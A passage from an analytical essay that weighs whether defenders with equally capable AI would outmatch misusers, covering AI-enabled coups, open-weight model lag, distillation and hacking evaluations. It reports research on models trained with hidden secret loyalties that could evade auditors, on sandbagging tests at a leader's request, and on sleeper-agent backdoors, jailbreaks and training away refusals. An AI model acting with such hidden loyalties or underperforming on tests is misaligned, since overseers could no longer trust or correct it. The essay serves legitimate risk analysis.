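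Even if some technologies favor offense, the outmatching argument's conclusion that small groups couldn't gain a decisive advantage mostly holds, but it doesn't support a low estimate of the deaths they could cause. An easily made pathogen with no practical defense would raise Christiano's 22% estimate for AI takeover much less than his 9% estimate for mass death from other causes. An author who measures risk in deaths therefore can't rate misuse low merely because defenders will have equally good AI. The author also needs a reason to think that weapons like this won't exist, or that the people willing to use them won't be able to get them.

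## The reply that the most dangerous misusers may hold the best systems

The attackers in Bostrom's and Nielsen's examples start out weak and make up for it with a cheap weapon. But the leaders in Shlegeris's power concentration scenarios, or a leading state, could control AI that nobody else can match. If such misusers are the main danger, the premise that defenders have equally capable AI is false.

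### A different attacker, a different remedy

Richard Ngo discussed bioweapons in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI. Someone worried about terrorists will want to keep powerful models off the internet. But someone worried about states with bioweapons programs might want more open models, because those states will have AI whether or not anybody publishes a model, and published models could help everyone else defend themselves.

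Publishing a model to protect people from a hostile state also makes it available to terrorists, so reducing one risk increases the other. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes a similar conflict between controlling AI and distributing it. Restricting the best AI to a few trusted parties makes terrorism harder but gives those parties an advantage over everyone else. The outmatching argument relies partly on such restrictions to keep the best models from terrorists.

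Ngo would go further and stop dividing threats into misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems act as agents, misusing one means telling it to do something on its own, and what follows may look the same as if the AI had decided to do it. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Such coalitions range from terrorist groups to large institutions, and he thinks people can usually work against one without knowing whether a human or an AI is in charge.

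For the outmatching argument, a coalition's size and the quality of its AI matter more than whether a human or a misaligned AI leads it. But the distinction still matters to the argument's supporters, who expect misaligned AI to be worse than human misusers because the defenders' own systems may join it. Whether a human misuser could also win over those systems is a separate question, though a terrorist probably could not.

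### What alignment does for the people in charge

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group, the alignment target. If the target is one company's leadership, a perfectly aligned AI may harm everyone else. Expanding the target to everyone whose interests matter morally removes this conceptual problem, but in practice whoever can retrain the model can still change the target.

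How much a person can change a model's behavior depends on their access to it. Anyone who can use a model can try to jailbreak it. Retraining it with human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, requires at least a service that lets customers adjust the model. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by inserting patterns into its internal activity, usually requires the developer's access. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gains nearly the same powers as the developer.

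Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques, and the improvements they foresee, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A would-be dictator, like a terrorist, needs an AI that follows instructions. The most useful one would also adapt as its owner's wishes changed, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call dynamic alignment.

Research on robustness might avoid this, because keeping a model's behavior stable under unusual or hostile inputs could block jailbreaks without giving anyone finer control over the model. But this mostly protects against misuse by users, since a developer can choose which behavior to make stable.

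The paper covers only a few techniques and calls the matter "necessarily speculative." It also compares alignment with a world where powerful AI is uncontrollable, which has dangers of its own, so it doesn't show that alignment research makes the world more dangerous overall. It does show that aligned AI, which the outmatching argument assumes, would help an ambitious chief executive at least as much as it would help the police.

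### From exclusive access to control

The most detailed account of how someone might use that control is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and two commenters on the AI 2027 exchange, Davidson and Finnveden. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They argue that if everyone had such AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. They worry that only a few people might have it.

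The path begins when one AI project pulls ahead of the rest. Training costs are rising, so fewer organizations can afford to compete, and a government might merge the remaining projects to keep their work secret. The first project to automate AI research could also improve its systems much faster than its rivals improve theirs.

Access could then narrow inside the leading project. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and some employees can use versions with few safety restrictions. Those employees need access because they do the research, but if AI does the research, senior leaders can shut everyone else out, perhaps citing security. They could also hide how capable their AI is. When the report came out in April 2025, companies did not have to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally. A leader could also tell a loyal model to do badly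 on tests.

The next step is to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler normally needs. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of these can refuse an order, leak a plan or go on strike. AI systems that do the same jobs could take orders from one person. Barak similarly worries about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter," meaning AI tax officials that wouldn't resign or blow the whistle if a government told them to pursue its political opponents.

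The plotter must finally control enough force, or enough of the government, before anyone can respond. Forethought describes four routes that use military AI:

- A military deploys AI systems that obey one leader even when the order is illegal.
- A developer sells the military AI with a secret loyalty to the developer's chief executive.
- Someone with far better hacking ability than everyone else takes over military robots and drones.
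- A group secretly builds its own robot army.

The first three routes require a military to have already deployed highly autonomous systems, but not necessarily everywhere. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought adds that AI could help with conventional coups, for example by finding legal weaknesses in a constitution.

Secret loyalties matter most for comparing human misuse with misaligned AI. A chief executive could order AI systems that do research to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems that governments buy. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, although Forethought considered the deception basic and easy to discover. If the method worked on advanced AI, the defenders' systems would change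 sides during the coup, which supporters of the outmatching argument usually expect only from misaligned AI.

A head of government whose military AI is openly loyal to them might not need more capable AI than their opponents. Opposition politicians could have equally good AI chatbots, analysts and hackers but no army. Equally capable AI therefore protects people less when one side also controls the institutions through which AI acts.

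### How plausible the path is

Forethought doesn't put a probability on the whole path, and several steps could fail. Militaries test what they buy, and Forethought expects pressure for their AI to follow the law as well as orders. But it thinks these safeguards could weaken in a war or other crisis, or if a popular leader demanded loyal systems.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Forethought offers such an explanation. It argues that with AI workers, there would be no humans who could refuse to cooperate, and that outside auditors with weaker AI might miss a secret loyalty.

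In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin is less worried about this outcome than about war. Martin rates "expansionist stable totalitarianism," in which one ideology uses an AI advantage to control the rest of humanity permanently, as low in plausibility but moderate to high in severity. The ratings reflect initial judgment rather than a model, and they concern something much larger than a coup, since a coup may leave other countries free.

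Someone who seizes one middle-sized country doesn't have a decisive advantage, because foreign rivals remain. Forethought answers that rapid AI progress might let the leading country dominate all others, so whoever took over that country could end up controlling much of the world. That outcome would require a lead over foreign states as well as domestic opponents.

### How large and how long a lead must be

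*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements from prominent people in AI who think a short lead could be enough. Aschenbrenner has written that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself, which fits the exception he made in 2021 for sudden jumps in capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that a country could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage.

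Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. If that happened, a project four months ahead would have a lead about as large as ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a much weaker model that OpenAI had released some three years earlier.

The toy model of attackers and defenders gives a rough idea of whether that would be enough. Suppose attack and defense take equal resources, and a leading company controls 5 of the world's 100 units of resources. If everyone else mobilizes a tenth of the remaining 95, the company wins when its AI gets more than 1.9 times as much out of each unit as theirs does. If they mobilize everything, it needs more than 19 times as much.

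| The misuser's share of resources | Efficiency advantage needed if others mobilize a tenth | If others mobilize everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times | 99 times |
| 5% | 1.9 times | 19 times |
| 20% | None | 4 times |

For comparison, Forethought cites a trend in which the compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. If a 27-fold advantage carried over to everything the company did in a conflict, the company could beat 95% of the world's resources, fully mobilized. That assumption is very generous, because real resources include soldiers, factories and land, and better software doesn't make them 27 times as effective within four months.

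The lead also has to last long enough for someone to use it. A rival four months behind will reach the leader's present level in four months unless something slows it down. That might be enough time to hack robots a military has already deployed, but probably not to build an army from nothing. To build one, the leader would have to hold rivals back, which Forethought suggests it could do by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or sabotaging their training runs.

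*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead to dominate their rivals. Perhaps no single step in capability is decisive, so a country with level-30 AI would dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Adding compute and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than advancing the frontier. Followers can also train on the outputs of the leader's models. On a five-level scale of security, where level 5 can withstand the most capable states, people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, so a well-resourced state could probably steal the leading model. A state that feared permanent defeat might also attack the leader's data centers.

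Recent history gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had not gained a durable lead in capability over China, despite having roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracting $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. But this was before AI could automate AI research, and it doesn't show how large a gap one company could hide with an unreleased model.

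Most of these obstacles limit a country's lead over other powerful countries, but they do much less to protect its own citizens. A foreign intelligence service might steal the leading model, but a parliament or a newspaper couldn't, and a foreign government that obtained the model might have no interest in preventing a coup. A group could therefore have too small a lead to take over the world but a large enough one to take over its own country.

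### Rival companies, rival states and public oversight

Other AI companies could be among the best checks on an AI company's chief executive who tries to seize power. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, built with models from different AI projects, so that no one company could subvert enough of it to stage a coup. This seems more promising against a human plotter than against misaligned AI, because similar training methods might make every company's AI misaligned but wouldn't make them all loyal to the same executive. A head of government is harder to check this way, since every provider may have to follow the government's orders.

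Rival states might deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. *Against racing to AGI* calls this idea worth considering but doubtful as a permanent solution, because research on better algorithms doesn't require huge data centers. Such threats could also be very dangerous. If projects became hard to hack or sabotage, states could stop them only with missile strikes, and a mistaken belief about what was happening inside a data center could start a war.

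Within a democracy, Barak puts more trust in oversight. He warns that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, so they may not be able to restrain a government that acts at AI speed. He proposes giving overseers, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI too. An AI monitor could read secret documents that no outside human may see, report only what its rules allow, and then have its memory erased. A department also couldn't hide evidence from it among thousands of pages.

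This would restore some of the parity that exclusive access takes away, but it depends on legislators having the right to inspect the records and on someone enforcing their decisions. An AI might find proof of an illegal order within seconds, but that would achieve little if machines loyal to the plotter had already replaced the only people able to make an arrest.

Forethought also wants developers to share their AI more widely, but its advice depends on the capability. It recommends publishing most AI that is good at strategy, giving hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and keeping weapons research restricted and overseen by several government bodies. Its general rule is that no dangerous capability should belong to only one actor. This is a useful compromise between stopping terrorists and stopping coups, because a few dozen independent auditors and legislators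 can have access even if the public does not.

### Whether models should refuse

Forethought also recommends training models to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Human reluctance to follow illegal orders has long protected democracies, so replacing people with AI that never refuses would remove that protection.

Barak agrees that AI should have good character, but he thinks relying on it to prevent power concentration is "doomed to fail." He wouldn't want a model to have the independence this requires. He thinks Edward Snowden's leak of secret documents about American surveillance helped civil liberties, but he doesn't want an AI making the same decision. He also doubts that an AI would know when it was taking part in a coup. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbor, while an AI inside a classified facility may see only what its operators show it. He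 also expects strong pressure to use models that refuse less, because soldiers need predictable equipment.

Developers can also train refusals away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a highly capable agent that wanted to resist misuse might succeed, but few customers want an assistant that resists its users. Some safety researchers also aim for AI that people can correct, and such a system may accept a dictator's corrections too.

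Barak's objection is persuasive when the model would have to judge a constitutional crisis, but weaker against narrow rules, such as a ban on secretly making another model loyal to one person. Even that rule is hard to apply, because safety researchers sometimes train such models to test whether they can detect them. Forethought suggests that a model could help with this kind of work only after several people had approved it. The protection would then come mostly from those people, which is close to what Barak wants.

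Somebody must also decide the rules, and governments and companies already disagree about them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand in February 2026 to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models, because its contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then excluded Claude from its supply chain as a security risk. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

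### What is left of the outmatching argument

The possibility that leaders might misuse AI refutes the claim that every misuser would be outmatched, but not the claim that weak actors would be. A terrorist cell doesn't gain an army or an unreleased model because a leader who has one might misuse it. How far the AI available to such groups trails the best systems is a separate question, and the gap may still favor the defenders.

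Barak's position is consistent with this narrower version, since he lists concentration of power as a separate way for the future to go wrong. An author who counts both kinds of threat as "misuse" can't rely on the outmatching argument to keep the total risk low, and would need another reason to expect restraint from leaders, such as good oversight or a lack of interest in absolute power.

This reply is a particular problem for researchers who put a high probability on AI takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that if a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity, the people controlling an aligned one could use it to do the same. Someone could accept this and still think takeover by AI more likely, perhaps because alignment will probably fail or because most leaders don't want to rule the world, but neither reason depends on defenders outmatching misusers.

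The two dangers can also occur together. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. Forethought similarly thinks a coup carried out with deceptively misaligned AI might succeed only until the AI took over. Christiano would presumably count that case toward his 22% for AI takeover, even though it began with a person misusing a system that seemed to obey.

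## How far attackers trail the best AI

Criminals, terrorists and poorer states rarely build leading AI models. They can pay for a company's model and try to get around its safeguards, or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter because its developer has published the weights. Researchers usually estimate the frontier lag, the time a new capability takes to reach weaker actors, by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones.

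### The measured lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 93 days on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag from the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The gap grew by another 29 days because no better open-weight model had come out by December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models had come out two to six months behind.

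Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months it found for 2023 to October 2025. This test favors open-weight models because they count as caught up even if they score slightly lower. If they had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

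Government testers have tended to find longer lags. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this open-weight Chinese model, released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4, which CAISI tested in April.

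Hacking ability matters more for misuse than general ability does. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and got a figure near the top of AISI's range.

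| Estimate | Period or date | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | General | 93 days |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
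| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

On these figures, the defenders' AI is two to eight months ahead, which is more than the premise of equal capability requires. The lag has no clear trend. It grew slightly on Epoch's general measure and shrank on AISI's hacking tests, and the other figures are hard to compare because they come from different methods.

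The true lag may be longer than most of these estimates. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this. The model scored 75% on a public set of programming problems, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 42% on a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. The private test may be harder, but a criminal's target will not resemble a public benchmark either. Companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so the comparison leaves those models out.

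Headlines give a less consistent picture. Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, when Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported tests of models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A model can therefore match the frontier at one skill and be far behind at another, and readers can't tell which skills those are from an average lag.

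### What shortens the lag

Open release does the most to give weak actors capable AI, and nobody can reverse it. A developer can't monitor, ban or update copies people have already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy can also train away its refusals, though sometimes they don't need to. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

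Defenders also benefit when developers release models openly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's defense would have been weaker if developers had kept such models private.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps the developers of open-weight models keep up. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train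 a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can use it many times.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors. In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

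A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen the lag considerably by detecting and blocking bulk collection of their models' answers. Blocking it would have less effect if Chinese developers' own improvements also helped narrow the gap.

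AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. A developer that depends on distillation also has to wait until a stronger model is available to query, so it can shorten the lag but can't easily eliminate it.

Attackers can close the gap by stealing a leading model's weights, which gives them the best AI immediately. The most likely thief is a capable state, which would have good reasons not to share the model with a terrorist group. But a poorer state on good terms with the thief might get a copy, and a careless thief could lose control of the weights.

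An attacker who jailbreaks a company's newest model also has no lag, at least until the company notices and closes the account. The lag of open-weight models is therefore best understood as an upper limit on how far behind an attacker will be, provided the attacker can run those models.

### The adaptation buffer

The lag gives defenders time. After a leading company's model first becomes able to do something dangerous, governments and other firms can work on fixing software, stockpiling equipment or changing the law until weaker actors get the same ability. People who work on AI policy call this interval an adaptation buffer.

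Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this lag exists. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper over time to train a model to a given level of performance. More people can then afford a model that good (the access effect), and those who already spend the most can train a better one for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and those capabilities then spread.

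The lag helps defenders only once they know about the danger. If a company takes three months to release or disclose a capability and open-weight models match it four months after that, defenders outside the company get only four months of a seven-month lag. Early access, which Anthropic arranged for selected defenders with Mythos, can give those defenders some of the other three months.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year. A four-month lag is a gap of 2 points at the slower pace and nearly 5 at the faster one.

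Epoch itself measured an even larger gap for early 2026, of 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain 8 points. This is another reason to think the four-month figure understates how far open-weight models trail.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation with METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so closed models could do tasks about 1.74 times as long. If that doubling time halved while the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, also found that open-weight models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If that continued,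 the gap would close.

A wider gap would help defenders in a direct contest because their AI would be stronger relative to the attackers', but it wouldn't delay the attackers' next capability. Defenders would also have to prepare for a larger jump in attackers' capabilities within the same four months, and faster AI research wouldn't make hospitals install updates faster.

### Who has the compute

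Zuckerberg's defense of open release relies on governments and institutions having more compute than bad actors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a dataset of the largest AI systems, and China had about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest.

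These shares are rough, since the data covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and they are well over a year old. Private investment has kept growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023. No comparable figures exist for criminals and terrorists, who rent or steal the computing power they use, but their share must be tiny.

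In the toy model of attackers and defenders, the attackers' share of compute matters much more than a lag of a few months. Suppose a criminal group has one ten-thousandth of the defenders' compute, and the defenders devote 1% of theirs to stopping it. They still have 100 times as much as the group. If the compute needed for a given standard of AI falls by a factor of three each year, the trend Forethought cites, a four-month lead makes the defenders' compute about 1.4 times as effective, which raises their advantage from 100 to about 144. Even with an open-weight model as good as the defenders' best, the group would have little chance in a contest for control.

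The same figures show that governments own so little compute that they could not mobilize much for defense without the companies' help.

A single attack costs little to attempt. AISI ran models through a simulated attack on a company's network, and each long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's models at advertised prices. The estimate was $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. A group that can't rent specialized chips without attracting attention could therefore still use models that are up to a year behind the frontier.

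### From access to harm

Having a capable model is different from being able to hurt people with it, though in biology, tests of knowledge have suggested that the difference might be small. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which several leading models outperformed human virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work, suggesting that they could help novices carry out dangerous experiments.

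In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of tasks in a real laboratory, either with access to AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either.

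The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary people into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase. A doubling could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

The models have also improved since then. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models of mid-2025, scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, and an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, reached 148 in January 2026. The trial's results therefore apply roughly to what anyone could download at the start of 2026, as far as a general index can show. By April, the best closed model in Epoch's data had reached 159. Novices might not do as badly with that model, or with the open-weight models that have matched it since.

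Novices may fail because they contaminate samples or misjudge when cells are healthy, mistakes a trained biologist already knows how to avoid. A biologist might instead need help with planning or design, which the trial didn't test. A poorer state is more worrying than a terrorist cell in this respect, because it may already employ people who can do the laboratory work and lack only some of the expertise that AI could supply. A determined group could also practice for longer than participants in a trial.

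Hacking requires less from the user than laboratory work does, because an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself. How novices perform in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of what they could do with a hacking agent.

### Dangerous without being the best

Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if given initial access.

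The best models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. An attacker with a weaker model can make up much of the difference by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 12 attempts give about the same overall chance as one attempt by a model that succeeds 70% of the time. At the prices AISI found for other open-weight models, 12 attempts would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

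This arithmetic is too favorable to the attacker because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might lock an intruder out after the first alarm. Still, a small business with no security staff may resemble the simulation quite closely. The 10% figure also comes from only ten attempts, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 25%.

Software developers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the update reaches users. By October 2026, an open-weight model could use such fixes to work out how to attack people who didn't have the update yet. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which Barry placed six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Somebody with a better model could have found the flaws first, but users were exposed because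 they hadn't received fixes that already existed.

When an attack only needs to exploit an existing weakness, how far attackers lag behind the best AI determines when the danger arrives. The defenders' lead prevents harm only if they use it to remove the weakness.

### Measurements that would test the premise

Average lag in general ability is a poor measure of whether weak actors are safely behind. It would be better to measure the lag separately for each dangerous skill, using private tests. The lag would run from the day a company first had the capability internally to the day someone could use it without working safeguards, whether through a download, a theft or a jailbreak. If this lag were regularly longer than defenders need to fix the relevant weakness, the premise would have strong support. If jailbreaks usually ended it within days of a model's release, the four-month lag of open-weight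 models would offer little protection.

Simulated networks should also include active defenders with AI of their own. If the best models could still break in and open-weight models almost never could, being a few months behind would be a serious handicap for attackers. If both broke in about equally often, or if the weaker models succeeded after a few dozen cheap attempts, the defenders' better AI would not be providing the expected protection.

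A successful crackdown on distillation would help settle the dispute over how much it matters. If American companies blocked most distillation and Chinese models went from four months behind to ten, weak actors would probably fall further behind too, because they depend on the models Chinese developers publish.

For biology, the most useful measurement would be a larger version of the trial by Hong and colleagues, with current open-weight models and with trained biologists as well as novices. If neither group did much better with AI than without it, defenders could worry less about how quickly models spread. If only the biologists did much better, the concern would shift toward states and well-funded groups, which are fewer but much harder to stop with refusals and account bans.

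## Whether defenders would act in time

The months between a capability's first appearance and its spread to less powerful actors protect people only if somebody uses that time. In the toy model of attackers and defenders, a group with 1% of the world's resources won an otherwise even contest when defenders mobilized a hundredth of their resources instead of a tenth.

Supporters of the outmatching argument say little about how defenders would get protection from terrorists and criminals, presumably because nearly everyone wants it. Somebody has to notice the threat, pay for the protection, have the legal authority to use it, trust their AI's output, and install the protection everywhere an attacker might target. Short delays at each step can together use up a lead of several months, even if nobody makes an obvious mistake.

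### Noticing the threat

A company that builds a powerful model is usually the first to learn what it can do, and may also be the first to see criminals using it. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) describes an extortionist who had Anthropic's Claude break into networks, choose which data to steal and work out how much to demand. Anthropic caught the extortionist, but probably couldn't have done so if the extortionist had used a downloaded model.

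Other people then have to believe the company's warnings. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, a 2026 blog post, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws better than other models do, and objected that the company was withholding details. Such suspicion is reasonable, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises the product, but it delays the response when the warning is true.

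Government agencies can help because they aren't selling the model. On December 1, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which calls on all organizations to reconsider their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC did this because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it.

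An engineered disease would be harder to recognize than a new hacking skill, because at first it might look like a natural outbreak. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak recommends systems that detect new viruses early, and such systems would be worth having even if nobody attacked.

### Accepting the cost

Barak blames insecure software partly on developers' weak incentives to fix flaws, and gives TeX, a typesetting program by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, as a rare exception. Few companies could sell software without adding features, but Knuth stopped adding them to TeX in 1990. He has only fixed bugs since then, and the program now has almost none.

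To see how these incentives delay defenders, suppose a breach would cost a software company $1 million and its customers $9 million, and preventing it costs $50,000 a year. Prevention saves money overall once the annual risk of a breach passes 0.5%, but it saves the company money only once the risk passes 5%. AI could therefore make a breach ten times as likely before the company had a financial reason to respond, even if the company understood the danger perfectly.

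Britain's recent experience is consistent with this. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Keeping old equipment may have been a sensible way to save money when few criminals had the skill to attack it. Now attackers can switch to a better model in an afternoon, while an organization might need several budget years to replace its old equipment.

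### Being allowed to act

Defenders must obey laws that attackers ignore. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic's policy for reporting flaws, covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorization to study it. A criminal with an equally good model can probe a hospital's software without asking anyone. A defender who learns that a stranger's server is vulnerable also usually can't log in and repair it.

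Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine a future in which organizations use AI to write their own fixes for software they have bought, without waiting for the vendor. This could save weeks, but they note questions about whether the fixes would be correct and compatible, and who would be liable if one broke something.

The law also gives defenders powers that attackers lack. Police can get warrants, demand records from internet companies and arrest people, and a government can spend public money and ask for the public's cooperation. These powers help most against someone who needs weeks of visible preparation, and much less against an attack that is over within an hour or someone whose preparations are legal until the last step.

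AI companies' safeguards can also hinder defenders. Security professionals test a system by attacking it, so their requests to a model can look the same as a criminal's. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a Cyber Verification Program that lets approved professionals work without certain safeguards when they look for flaws or carry out simulated attacks. The company would have little need for this program if its safeguards never blocked legitimate work, but the program's existence doesn't show how much they block.

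In October 2026 Anthropic merged the program with Project Glasswing to create three tiers of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Any approval process is probably easier for a bank's security team than for a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software in the evenings. The volunteer may find it simpler to download an open-weight model, as a criminal would, and then neither has the best AI.

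### Trusting the AI's advice

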